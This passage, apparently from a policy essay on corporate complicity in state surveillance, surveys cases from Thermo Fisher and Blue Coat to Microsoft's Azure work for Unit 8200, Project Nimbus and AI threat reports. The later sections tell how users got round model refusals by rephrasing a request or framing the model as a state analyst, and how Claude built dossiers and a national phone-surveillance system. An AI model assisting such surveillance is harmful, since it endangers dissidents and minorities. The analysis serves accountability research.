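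A product can be tailored to a group without sorting people by group, as DNA kits show. The American company Thermo Fisher sold Chinese police kits that measure stretches of DNA whose length varies from person to person. Choosing stretches that vary a lot within a population makes two of its members less likely to match by chance. Thermo Fisher marketed kits as suited to China's population, including Uyghurs and Tibetans. The company says the kits cannot distinguish between ethnic groups.

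Both claims can be true, because a kit can identify individual Uyghurs more reliably without showing that anyone is a Uyghur. The same improvement would help police clear an innocent Uyghur suspect. But the marketing is evidence that the company knew whom the police might test, at a time when the police were collecting DNA from much of Xinjiang's population. Thermo Fisher said in 2019 that it would stop selling the kits in Xinjiang, and it later stopped sales in Tibet. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Xinjiang's police were still getting the company's equipment through Chinese companies.

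The Associated Press published a much broader investigation of American suppliers in September 2025. Its reporters used marketing material, procurement records and a large leak from Landasoft, a Chinese company that made policing software for Xinjiang. Many of the American products were standard, including chips, servers, databases and hard drives. Landasoft, a former IBM partner, did the tailoring for its own software, which drew on IBM's i2, a program analysts use to map connections between people, phones and vehicles. IBM said it had ended the relationship in 2014 and was not responsible for any later misuse of old systems.

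The investigation also shows why advertising is unreliable evidence that a company customized its product. Seagate had advertised hard drives in China as "tailor-made" for police video systems that used AI, but a drive made for continuous video recording works just as well in a shopping centre. Companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate customization when they are selling a product, and a legal reason to play it down when someone accuses them. Their brochures are better evidence of what they knew about the buyer.

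### Ordinary network equipment

In October 2011, the activist group Telecomix published records from web filters in Syria. The filters were made by Blue Coat, an American company whose products many offices used to block unsuitable websites. Blue Coat acknowledged that at least 13 of its devices were in Syria and said it had thought they were going to Iraq. A distributor in Dubai had arranged the sale and later paid a $2.8 million penalty for breaking American export rules.

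The Syrians had adapted the filters by writing their own rules. In *Censorship in the Wild* (2014), Chaabane and colleagues analysed the leaked records of roughly 750 million requests and found that the filters blocked only about 1 per cent of traffic, partly by matching words such as "proxy" and "Israel" in web addresses. Entering such a list takes no specialist skill. Blue Coat resembles supplier A, which sells a standard model without knowing about the ministry, but Blue Coat might have found out sooner, because its devices sent it automatic status messages. The company said that it did not monitor where these messages came from.

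Nokia Siemens Networks knew who its client was when it supplied Iran with a mobile network. The network included an interception feature, which many countries require so that police with a warrant can listen to calls. The company also supplied a monitoring centre where officials could listen. After Iran crushed protests over the 2009 election, the company said the system could monitor only local calls and not the internet. An executive told the European Parliament in 2010 that the company should have understood the problems in Iran better before the sale.

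The journalist Isa Saharkhiz, whom Iranian officers had arrested after tracing his phone, sued Nokia Siemens in the United States in 2010 but withdrew the suit that year. By then the company had sold its monitoring-centre business, which became Trovicor, the subject of a later complaint in Germany. The interception feature is acceptable elsewhere because its use requires a warrant. A government that ignores warrants is likely to use the same feature differently, even if the supplier hasn't changed the code.

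Sandvine, a Canadian company, sold equipment that can inspect and block internet traffic. After the disputed presidential election in Belarus in August 2020, Bloomberg reported that the government had used Sandvine's equipment to block much of the internet. Sandvine cancelled the deal in September and withdrew its support. It said its preliminary investigation had found custom code inserted into its product to stop the free flow of information.

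Sandvine's excuse was that someone else had customized its product. That excuse is weaker because equipment like Sandvine's already lets its owner write rules about which traffic to slow or stop, so the custom code may have done little more than extend an ordinary function. Sandvine's decision to withdraw support counts in its favour, since B, the supplier that knows about the hunt for dissidents, does not withdraw its support.

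Nexa says that Egypt replaced Nexa's system with Sandvine's. In 2024 the American government restricted exports to Sandvine over its sales to Egypt. It lifted the restrictions that October, after the company agreed to leave dozens of countries.

### The cases side by side

| Supplier and client | Standard product | What was adapted, and by whom | How it came to light | Company's answer | Outcome |
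|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amesys, Libya | Internet interception | Search criteria, by Libya and allegedly French staff; custom phone tools only proposed | Abandoned office, leaked documents | Small contract; Libya ran the system | Investigation apparently complete |
| Nexa, Egypt | Traffic analysis | Nothing documented | Press investigation | Metadata only; France approved the sale | Charges quashed, but investigation left open |
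| Hacking Team, Ethiopia and others | Spyware | Bait for particular targets, by company staff | Leaked emails and support records | Lawful sales to governments | Lost its general export licence |
| FinFisher, Bahrain | Spyware | No custom feature documented; staff gave technical support | Malware analysis, leaked support records | Denied the sale | Activists may sue Bahrain |
| DarkMatter, UAE | Hacking tools | Attacks on particular people, by contractors | Former staff, court records | Denied such operations | Three former managers paid penalties |
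| NSO, various | Spyware | Nothing for a single client; NSO ran much of each attack | Court record | Clients choose targets | Liable to WhatsApp; appealed |
| Huawei and Megvii | Video equipment, face recognition | Uyghur alarm, tested by both | Test report | Only a test | No known sale |
| Dahua | Cameras and software | Uyghur warning, by Dahua | Technical guide | Denied detecting ethnicity | No known court case |
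| Alibaba | Cloud image analysis | Ethnic label, by Alibaba | Technical documentation | Only a test | Removed the label |
| Thermo Fisher, China | DNA kits | Kits suited to local populations, by the company | Marketing, research, procurement records | Kits cannot detect ethnicity | Stopped sales in Xinjiang and Tibet |
| IBM, Xinjiang | Link-analysis software | Policing system, by Landasoft | Leaked company records | Ended the partnership in 2014 | No known court case |
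| Blue Coat, Syria | Web filter | Blocking rules, by the client | Leaked device records | Thought the devices were for Iraq | Distributor penalized |
| Nokia Siemens, Iran | Mobile network, monitoring centre | Nothing documented | Press report | Local calls only; later expressed regret | Sold the business; suit withdrawn |
| Sandvine, Belarus | Traffic management | Custom code, by someone else according to Sandvine | Press report | Product misused | Cancelled the deal |

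In four of these fourteen cases, companies tailored products to an ethnic group or population, but none clearly shows a supplier doing so at one client's request. Hacking Team and DarkMatter are the clearest examples of companies whose staff worked on particular targets. In the Blue Coat, Sandvine and IBM cases, the client or another company apparently made the important adaptations. The strongest allegation that a foreign supplier designed repressive features for a single government is still the one against Cisco, and no court has tested it.

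The outcomes for the companies follow no clear pattern either. French judges pursued Amesys over a system that may have been largely standard, while the companies that built ethnic labels faced bad publicity and, in some cases, trade restrictions. NSO lost in court because it attacked an American company with the money to sue.

### Sales that leave no trace

These cases cannot show how common tailoring is, because tailored sales are more likely to come to light. A custom project produces specifications, test reports, training manuals and months of email, while a ministry's ordinary account produces little more than an invoice. Reporters also find a Uyghur alarm more newsworthy than a hard drive. Researchers who search technical guides for the word "Uyghur" can find custom features, but they will miss a standard program that police use to find Uyghurs by name.

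The public record could greatly overstate how often companies tailor their products. Suppose companies make 1,000 sales to repressive agencies and tailor the product in 100 of them. If 30 per cent of the tailored sales become public but only 2 per cent of the standard ones do, outsiders will learn of 30 tailored sales and 18 standard ones. They might conclude that companies tailor their products in more than 60 per cent of sales, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

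The record could also make customization seem a better sign of guilt than it is. Emails that reveal a custom project often also reveal what the staff knew about its purpose. When a company sells a standard product through a distributor, its staff may know just as much but have less reason to write it down. The companies that get caught will then mostly be those that customized their products knowing the purpose and those that sold standard products apparently without knowing it. Sellers like B, which know a lot but don't customize their products, will rarely appear.

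Some biases work the other way. A careful company can keep its custom work out of brochures, give the job to a local contractor or discuss it only in person. Leaks also depend on whom hackers dislike, and specialist spyware companies have had more leaks than firms that sell databases. The fourteen cases are the ones that investigators could document, so counting them more carefully would not remove these biases.

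Official records would help, but governments rarely publish them. Human Rights Watch asked all 27 members of the European Union for data on their exports of surveillance technology. The answers filled only a fraction of the gaps, because some were incomplete and many officials cited trade secrets, national security or foreign relations as reasons for withholding data. The researchers did find exports from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda. They also quote Bernd Lange, a member of the European Parliament, who complained in 2018 that such sales became public only through parliamentary inquiries and leaks.

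Even complete licensing data would miss the general-purpose products that need no licence. A better method would be to list everything one police agency used, however ordinary and whoever made it. The fall of a government occasionally makes this possible, as it did in Tripoli. The list would include the databases, office software and cloud accounts that nobody thought worth leaking, and would show how much of the agency's work depended on them.

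## Dedicated cloud and AI systems for security agencies

A security agency can watch a population using storage, computing power and AI models rented from the companies that serve banks and hospitals, instead of buying surveillance software. It can also ask for a version reserved for its own use. Such a version may have one or more of four quite different features, and critics tend to call it customized whichever it has.

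| Feature | What the supplier does | Ordinary reason | What it can add to an abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Separates the client's system or data from everyone else's | Secrecy | Hides the abuse, perhaps even from the supplier |
| Extra capacity | Provides more storage or computing power than the client has | Growing workload | Lets the client watch more people for longer |
| Altered behaviour | Changes what the system does or refuses to do | The standard version does the job badly or refuses it | Lets the system do part of the abuse |
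| Human support | Provides engineers or trainers | Complex systems are hard to run | Makes the abuse easier and shows staff what the system is for |

Supplier D fine-tunes a model to find dissidents, hosts it separately and teaches officers to use it, so it provides at least three of these. A company that hosts its standard model separately provides only isolation.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, commander of the Israeli military's surveillance agency, Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle. Sariel wanted to move much of the unit's secret data to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, an August 2025 investigation with an Israeli-Palestinian outlet and a Hebrew-language one, the unit got a separate area of Azure and used it from 2022 to store phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West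 Bank. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence.

Azure's extra storage capacity changed the surveillance most. Israel had long intercepted Palestinian calls, but officers had to choose their targets in advance. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. With Azure, the unit could keep the calls of millions of people, usually for about a month, and retrieve the past conversations of anyone who later became of interest. By July 2025, Microsoft's Dutch data centres held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may have belonged to other units.

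Three sources from the unit told the Guardian that the archive had helped officers prepare airstrikes. Officers also used it to find grounds for arresting people in the West Bank whom they had no good reason to detain.

Microsoft's engineers reportedly dealt with the unit daily in early 2022 and built extra layers of security as it instructed. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) cites a Guardian estimate that the company gave Israeli military intelligence 19,000 hours of engineering support during the war, equivalent to nearly ten people working full-time for a year. It is unclear how much of this work concerned the calls.

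Microsoft mainly customized the security of the service, and the company said it offers specific protections to retailers and financial firms too. The published evidence does not show that its engineers built anything to pick out Palestinians for arrest. The unit had its own program for rating text messages by how dangerous they seemed. If the unit stopped recording civilians, the security work would still be useful because the unit has other secrets to protect, and the storage would be useful as well. Microsoft therefore seems to have tailored its service to the unit but not to the abuse, and its largest contribution, storage, was the least tailored part.

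That makes what Microsoft knew more important, but it does not clear the company, because a general service can make an abuse possible on a much larger scale.

### What Microsoft knew and did

Microsoft says that Nadella attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes and that nobody discussed the content of the data. According to internal records seen by the Guardian, Sariel spoke of "sensitive workloads" without mentioning phone calls, and Nadella suggested starting with some of them and gradually working up to 70 per cent of the unit's data. Less senior staff apparently knew more. Engineers understood that the data would include raw intelligence and audio files, and one intelligence source said that you didn't "have to be a genius" to work out what the files were. Some employees in Israel had served in the unit.

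Microsoft replied that it had never known about the surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. Its headquarters may have believed this. IHRB argues that a first internal review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed people told the reviewers little. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, report that a later inquiry looked at the conflicting loyalties of staff in Tel Aviv. If headquarters was deceived, its executives are less to blame, but a company that takes revenue from a local office should not escape responsibility because only that office knew.

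In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It described Israel's defence ministry as an ordinary commercial customer, bound by its usual terms. After an investigation by the Guardian, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting. He said it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

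Israel's military had said in August that it operated within international law to counter terrorism, and that Microsoft had not been working with it on storing or processing data. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Smith's statement, in which he mentioned the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

Some of the intelligence sources defended the archive, saying it had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives. Sariel argued for watching everyone because teenagers unknown to the security services had carried out many of the stabbings and car attacks in 2015, and a list of suspects would have missed them. This is a serious argument for wider surveillance, but an archive of everybody's calls also gives officers a pretext for detaining almost anybody, and the sources say officers used it that way. The archive also failed to prevent the Hamas-led attacks of October 2023.

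Microsoft's withdrawal may have done little to stop the surveillance. According to Guardian extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit apparently moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the first report, and sources expected them to go to Amazon's cloud. The withdrawal also created a problem for an American prosecution. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* described a filing in the case of a man accused of taking part in the October 2023 attacks. Israel's security agency, the Shin Bet, said it had been unable to open the original recordings of his calls since Microsoft blocked the service. The defendant has asked the court to halt authentication of the copies, and no ruling has been reported.

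The head of Microsoft's Israeli business left in May 2026, along with several managers, and the company put the office under its French subsidiary, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. That month EFF and four other groups asked Microsoft to publish its findings in full. In June the company released the five-page *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which left the findings unchanged. In it, Microsoft promised stricter reviews before national security contracts and closer oversight of employees with foreign security clearances. Microsoft still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI translation. Globes expected Microsoft and the ministry to renew their contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

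### Project Nimbus

Microsoft could end the services because its standard terms applied. Google and Amazon may have given up that power. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud and AI services to the Israeli government. +972 Magazine's *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’* used leaked finance ministry documents to describe two unusual demands that the companies accepted:

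- They may not restrict Israel's use of the services, even if it breaks their own terms.
- If a foreign court orders them to hand over Israeli data and forbids them to disclose this, they must tip off the government secretly.

The signal was to be a payment whose amount corresponded to the foreign country's dialling code. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations when Davies and Abraham (2025) asked them about this for *Israel demanded Google and Amazon use secret ‘wink’ to sidestep legal orders*. Israel's finance ministry denied that it compels companies to break the law.

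Google also says that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract. But The Intercept (2024) found an official overview stating that only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply. The finance ministry would not release those terms, so outsiders cannot check how much of Google's policy still applies.

Israel understandably wanted protection, since a government that moves its tax office and hospitals to a foreign cloud does not want a boycott or a foreign court to shut them down. But it could have protected civilian services and left the suppliers free to suspend a military account used for abuses. If +972 is right about the ban on restrictions, Israel went much further than protecting civilian services required.

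Google's own staff warned it about this loss of control in an internal report before it signed the contract, according to The Intercept (2025). A lawyer who read parts of the report said Google knew that its products might be used to violate rights and that it would have limited ability to identify or reduce that risk. Google did not answer questions about what it can see. In a statement quoted by KQED, it said that Nimbus is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work. EFF notes that the contract includes the defence ministry and the Israeli Security Agency, and complained in April 2026 that neither company had taken meaningful action.

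Google and Amazon altered the contract, but none of this shows that they altered a product to help with an abuse. A technical test of tailoring would miss the change to the contract, although that change may matter more than an extra layer of security. Under the UN principles, a company that learns of an abuse should use its leverage to stop it, so a supplier that gave up its leverage to win the contract can't later use the lack of it as an excuse.

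### Palantir's platform and engineers

Palantir's standard product is hard to define. The American company sells software that joins a client's separate databases, so that a record in one appears beside related records in another. Its engineers often work with the client's staff to decide which records to connect and what officers should be able to search for. British hospitals and American soldiers can use much of the same code, but a large part of what they pay for is having it configured.

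US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used Palantir's software to manage investigations for more than a decade. In April 2025 it agreed to pay the company about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a new system meant to help officers choose whom to arrest, track people who leave the country and manage deportations from start to finish. ICE justified awarding the work without competition partly by pointing to Palantir's knowledge of how the agency operates. The work of Palantir's staff in fitting the product to ICE had therefore made the company harder to replace.

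Suppose an ICE officer wants a list of people in one city who have overstayed their visas. A Palantir engineer connects visa records to recent addresses, writes a rule that selects the overstayers and adds a button to the officer's screen. Palantir can call this configuration, because the platform is built for such tasks and an ICE employee might have done the work instead, while a critic can call it a custom tool for finding people to deport. Both descriptions are accurate, which is a good reason not to judge Palantir's complicity by whether the work is called customization.

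A more useful question is whom the rule selects and what will happen to them. Deporting someone who has overstayed a visa is lawful in the United States and most other countries, and the government says it is enforcing the law and protecting the public. Palantir says its clients control their data and its software restricts and records access. Someone who accepts that immigration enforcement is legitimate can still object if officers detain citizens by mistake or deny people a hearing, and the engineers would share responsibility if they knew the list regularly led to this. An engineer who wrote a rule selecting immigrants for attending protests, however, would be doing what supplier C does, whether or not the software's code changed.

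Embedded engineers also find it harder to claim ignorance, because officers tell them what they want and complain when they don't get it. Palantir itself rarely claims ignorance. IHRB recounts that when a protester accused the company of killing Palestinians, its chief executive, Alex Karp, answered, "Mostly terrorists. That's true." Palantir disputes some reports of its work for Israel, but here Karp was defending the use itself. Rebutting that defence requires showing that the killings were wrong, and proof that Palantir tailored the product is not enough.

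### Government versions of AI models

AI companies can change both how a model behaves and where it runs for a government. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies with access to classified networks. The company said the models refuse less often when working with classified material.

Reducing a model's refusals sometimes removes a safeguard, but it can also make the model useful for legitimate work. An analyst investigating a bomb plot, for example, needs a model that will summarize a report even though it is secret. Whether the change is tailored to an abuse depends on which requests the model now accepts. A version that summarizes classified reports but still refuses to rank journalists by their hostility to the government has not been adapted to repression. Outsiders can seldom test this because the models run on systems that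 only people with clearances can use.

Contract terms have led to a more public dispute. The US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and military users gained access to the company's model, Claude, partly through Palantir. IHRB reports that talks on new terms collapsed in February 2026, when the Pentagon insisted on permission for "any lawful use". Anthropic refused because it thought the phrase would allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and a federal court temporarily blocked the designation.

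The Pentagon said that it did not want to spy on Americans en masse, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. This argument has some merit, since voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a general cannot easily plan around a model whose maker may object partway through an operation. But Anthropic was declining to sell a service, which gives it much less power than deciding policy would. The requirement that operations be lawful also gives little protection where the law has not kept up with the technology. For example, an agency may be allowed to buy location records that a model can read in an afternoon, a task that would otherwise take a thousand analysts.

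OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep control of its safety filters and involve employees with security clearances. After criticism, it added wording against the deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. In this agreement, dedicated hosting and human support are meant as safeguards, because they keep the supplier close enough to notice misuse. They will work only if those employees can report what they see and the company is willing to act on it, and the experience of Microsoft's Israeli office gives reason to doubt this.

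Both companies' limits concern domestic surveillance, so they might not apply to a foreign intelligence agency recording the calls of people under occupation. Microsoft's rule against the mass surveillance of civilians is not restricted to domestic surveillance.

### Whether isolation excuses the supplier

Companies rely most on isolation when they say they did not know how a client used their systems. The defence has some merit, because a cloud company that read its clients' files to check for wrongdoing could also read a hospital's records or a newspaper's notes, and no government would store secrets with it. Smith said that Microsoft never opened the ministry's data during its review, and acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information the company could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

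Still, a supplier that cannot read a customer's files can learn a good deal about how its services are used. Microsoft found its evidence in its own business records, including its accounts and internal messages. A company that bills an intelligence agency for 11,500 terabytes of storage knows the amount and can ask why the agency needs so much space for audio. If the agency keeps the reason secret, the supplier at least knows that it is selling the storage without being told its purpose.

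Isolation therefore lowers a supplier's responsibility if the supplier would have given any bank the same privacy, but only if it had no reason to suspect the client. Lepora and Goodin count culpable ignorance as knowledge, and a company that agrees not to look at what a suspect client is doing chooses to remain ignorant. Isolation can add to that company's responsibility, because it also makes the abuse harder for anyone else to discover or stop.

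Before signing a contract, a supplier can reduce the problem by asking what kinds of data the client will store, keeping the right to suspend the service, and requiring checks by an independent auditor with a security clearance. An agency with real secrets could accept these terms without showing the company any files. An auditor chosen by the agency would be little help, and some agencies will refuse any auditor. The supplier then has to decide whether it trusts the agency enough to sell it a system that nobody outside the agency can inspect.

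## Repression with AI that nobody customized

An agency has to negotiate for a private area of a cloud, which gives the supplier a chance to ask questions. But if it only wants a language model, it can open an account in a few minutes or download a model without telling anyone. Supplier A may therefore already be helping with the ministry's hunt for dissidents without knowing about it. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published reports of security agencies and their contractors using ordinary access in this way.

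### What the AI companies found

In the earliest of these cases, the AI company contributed little. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, whose users were developing a tool to monitor social media. In sales pitches, they claimed that the tool looked for calls to join human rights protests abroad and passed them to the Chinese authorities. They used ChatGPT to write and edit the pitches and to debug the code. But the code mostly relied on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download, and OpenAI saw no evidence that the tool ever ran on OpenAI's models. OpenAI inferred the accounts' location partly from the users' writing in Chinese and working during mainland business hours.

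OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. ChatGPT helped with the proposal but did not build anything. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who wrote like Chinese public security staff and asked for a system to collect posts by "key persons" and send alerts. ChatGPT gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing data, which they could have found in a textbook.

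Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more serious cases, because in several the company's model, Claude, did part of the surveillance itself.

| User | What Claude did | What it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit | Wrote dossiers on clergy and Falun Gong followers, including leverage to use against them | Nothing reported |
| Chinese police academy student | Named 10 people to intercept, question or monitor | The first version of the request |
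| Possible contractor for Chinese state security | Profiled Uyghurs in Syria and drafted messages to recruit informants | Covert interrogation, fake personas on a large scale |
| Two Iranian security units | Analysed 155,216 tweets, helped pick out 39 opposition accounts and built tools to identify people online | Explicit profiling and propaganda |
| S2T, a surveillance vendor, or someone acting for it | Sorted social media users by location, social group and politics | Nothing reported |
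| Consultant for Mali's intelligence service | Wrote the software for a national phone surveillance system | Nothing reported |

These users adapted Claude by telling it what to do. One Chinese state security bureau wrote a staff manual with a prompt instructing Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. The users also did not need Anthropic's most powerful models. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that none of the surveillance cases involved them.

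Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. That could still greatly increase the number of victims, because if an investigation costs a tenth of what it used to, an agency can afford to investigate people it would previously have ignored. According to Anthropic, the religious affairs unit had once needed many teams of analysts, but with AI a single office was producing thousands of investigations a month.

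The companies chose which cases to publish, and none of the surveillance cases involves an American agency. They also see only what happens on their own systems, so they usually learn nothing about an official who runs a downloaded model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an exception, which the company discovered only because a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents. The reports described hundreds of staff and the use of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese models, on local computers.

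Chinese agencies have also publicly announced that they use AI. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, collects such announcements. Hangzhou said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was helping to process data in its "city brain", a system that combines information from across the city, and many police bureaus made similar announcements. Prison officials in Fujian said they were using DeepSeek to profile prisoners from their communications and family backgrounds. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so an agency can install a model without the company's help. But Ryan and colleagues warn that agencies and vendors have a motive to exaggerate, so these announcements are better evidence of what officials want than of what their software can do.

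### What a model can do without fine-tuning

Researchers have measured several of the abilities that these agencies used. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) tested how well ChatGPT could follow written instructions to sort tweets and news articles by topic, opinion and framing. ChatGPT was more accurate than paid crowd workers by about 25 percentage points on average, and each judgment cost less than a third of a cent. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues had language models guess traits such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit posts. The best model's first guess was correct about 85 per cent of the time.

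Models can also connect an anonymous account to a real person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that they do this better than older methods, and sometimes where those methods could not work at all. The researchers used only publicly available models and standard paid access. They conclude that people who keep posting under the same pseudonym should assume that someone can identify them, and that the risk grows with every detail they reveal.

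Fine-tuning can still improve the results. Bucher and Martini (2024) compared small fine-tuned models with larger models that were given only instructions, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The fine-tuned models were consistently better at classifying sentiment, approval, emotions and party positions in political texts. General models are much better now, so the gap may be smaller.

A ministry may not care much about that gap. If instructions alone find 800 of 1,000 hostile posts and fine-tuning would find 900, the ministry already has more people to question than it has officers. The gap may matter more to people who have written nothing hostile, because the police could question more of them by mistake if the model is less accurate. In that case, the customized model would do them less harm but would also catch more dissidents.

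Customization matters most in languages with few speakers. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models handled languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly to monitor public opinion in them, and that the Chinese state was funding special models to do this. They also reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for online censors and concluded that companies still needed people to recognize satire and coded speech. The tailoring test may therefore still catch some suppliers that help monitor Uyghurs, but miss those that help monitor people who write in Mandarin or English.

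### Custom software without the supplier's engineers

The Malian case is harder for the tailoring test because the client got a custom system even though the supplier had customized nothing. According to Digital Journal's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026), the consultant used Claude Code. It is a coding agent, a language model that writes software, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again until the program works. Someone who can describe a surveillance system in detail may no longer need a team of engineers to build it.

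The consultant's system, Lakana 360, covers all three of Mali's mobile networks and about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic says the system collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognizes people by voice when they change SIM cards, flags users of encryption and infers secret meetings. It can also write a dossier on the user of any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant designed the system to produce dossiers without requiring one.

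This resembles what the Falun Gong plaintiffs accused Cisco's engineers of doing, but nobody at Anthropic designed anything for Mali. Whether Anthropic tailored its product depends on whether the model's work counts as the company's own. If it does, every supplier of a coding agent tailors its product for all its customers, whatever their business, usually without knowing the purpose. If it does not, a supplier can provide nearly all the engineering for a national surveillance system and still pass the test. In either case, the test does not help us distinguish a complicit supplier from an innocent one.

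American criminal law has a similar difficulty. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, compares the prosecutions of FedEx and Backpage, a classified advertising website. Backpage's staff rewrote advertisements for prostitution and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators, and a jury convicted several of its managers. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but it treated the pharmacies like other customers, and prosecutors dropped the charges four days into the trial. The guide concludes that courts look at how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far the company shaped its business around the crime.

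Claude, a coding agent, gave the consultant help at least as detailed as anything Backpage's staff did for advertisers, but Anthropic offered that help to everyone on the same terms, as FedEx did with shipping. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that anyone at Anthropic meant to assist repression. In copyright law, after *Cox*, even proof that a company knew its customers were using its service to infringe would not be enough to make it liable.

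### Four ways to obtain a model

How much a supplier can see and stop depends on how the client gets the model.

| Form of access | Who runs the model | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The developer | Requests and answers, unless it has promised not to look | All further use |
| Licensed copy | The client | Whatever the contract lets it inspect | Updates and support |
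| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Nothing | Nothing |
| Resale through an integrator | Depends on the arrangement | The integrator's use, but perhaps not the final client | At most the integrator's access |

An integrator is a company that builds someone else's model into its own product. S2T seems to have been doing this for customers in the Gulf, and the developers of the Chinese monitoring tool planned to do it with Llama. The model's original developer may know only that a software company uses it heavily. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that people can fine-tune a model without telling its original developer why. It recommends that regulators focus on particular uses and everyone involved in them, because a general model's technical features reveal little about the harm it will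 do.

Hosting a model brings a supplier closer to the harm. Suppose the ministry sends supplier B 50,000 posts a day through an ordinary account, and B's computers assess each one. Supplier C fine-tunes a model, delivers a copy and has no further contact with the ministry. C's product is more closely tailored to finding the ministry's targets, but B is still doing part of the work when officers set out to make an arrest.

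B's model makes the judgment that the ministry acts on, even if B's staff decide nothing about these posts. That weakens any comparison B might draw with a telephone company, which only transmits what other people say. B can also stop providing the service at any time, whereas C cannot end its part once it has handed over a copy. After B learns about the hunt, it is choosing to continue each day it provides the service.

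A developer that releases open weights makes one decision for all users before it knows who they will be, so it is harder to blame than B for a particular ministry's hunt. Hospitals and dissidents also benefit from models that no company can watch or switch off. The case against releasing weights has to rest on what the developer could foresee about its users as a whole.

A rule against customization would give companies a reason to reorganize without making anyone safer. For example, an AI company could move the engineers who adapt its models for governments into a separate firm. The engineers would do the same work for the same clients, but the AI company could then say that it sells only a standard model. It might also learn less about abuses, because the engineers who hear what officers want would no longer report to it.

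### Knowledge, refusals and closed accounts

Grimmelmann and Widder's six factors are one alternative to the tailoring test. Another is to ask what a supplier knew about its client and how it used the control it had. The threat reports give some idea of how well this second test would work.

Checking customers when they sign up makes sense for large contracts, but it would have caught few of these users. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, and the Chinese users got around this restriction with VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from. The Malian consultant was a single subscriber, and Anthropic would have learned much less from the consultant's identity than from the requests, which concerned intercepting a whole country's phone calls. A supplier therefore has to learn about many of its clients from how they use the product.

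Refusals work best when the user states the purpose openly. Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest for the police academy student, then produced guidance naming 10 people after the student rephrased the request. It turned down the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling but wrote much of their surveillance software, which looks more like ordinary programming. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* offers little hope of blocking its own method, because the method divides deanonymization into summarizing, searching and ranking, and none of these steps looks harmful by itself.

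Even if a model refuses to help, the harm may still occur. The Chinese law enforcement user first asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to edit a report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The refusal still matters morally, because OpenAI's model did not help plan the campaign. But a company is still partly involved if its model refuses to plan a campaign and then edits a report on its progress.

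Closing an account stops only the help that the supplier is still providing. When Anthropic banned the Chinese users who relied on Claude for daily briefings, they had to find another model or go back to writing the briefings themselves. When Anthropic banned the Malian consultant, Lakana 360 kept running, because the intelligence service had installed it on its own computers with a local model. Klein says other users have moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards hindered them. A ban on someone building a surveillance system therefore has to come early, as it did with S2T, whose platform was still at the pilot stage.

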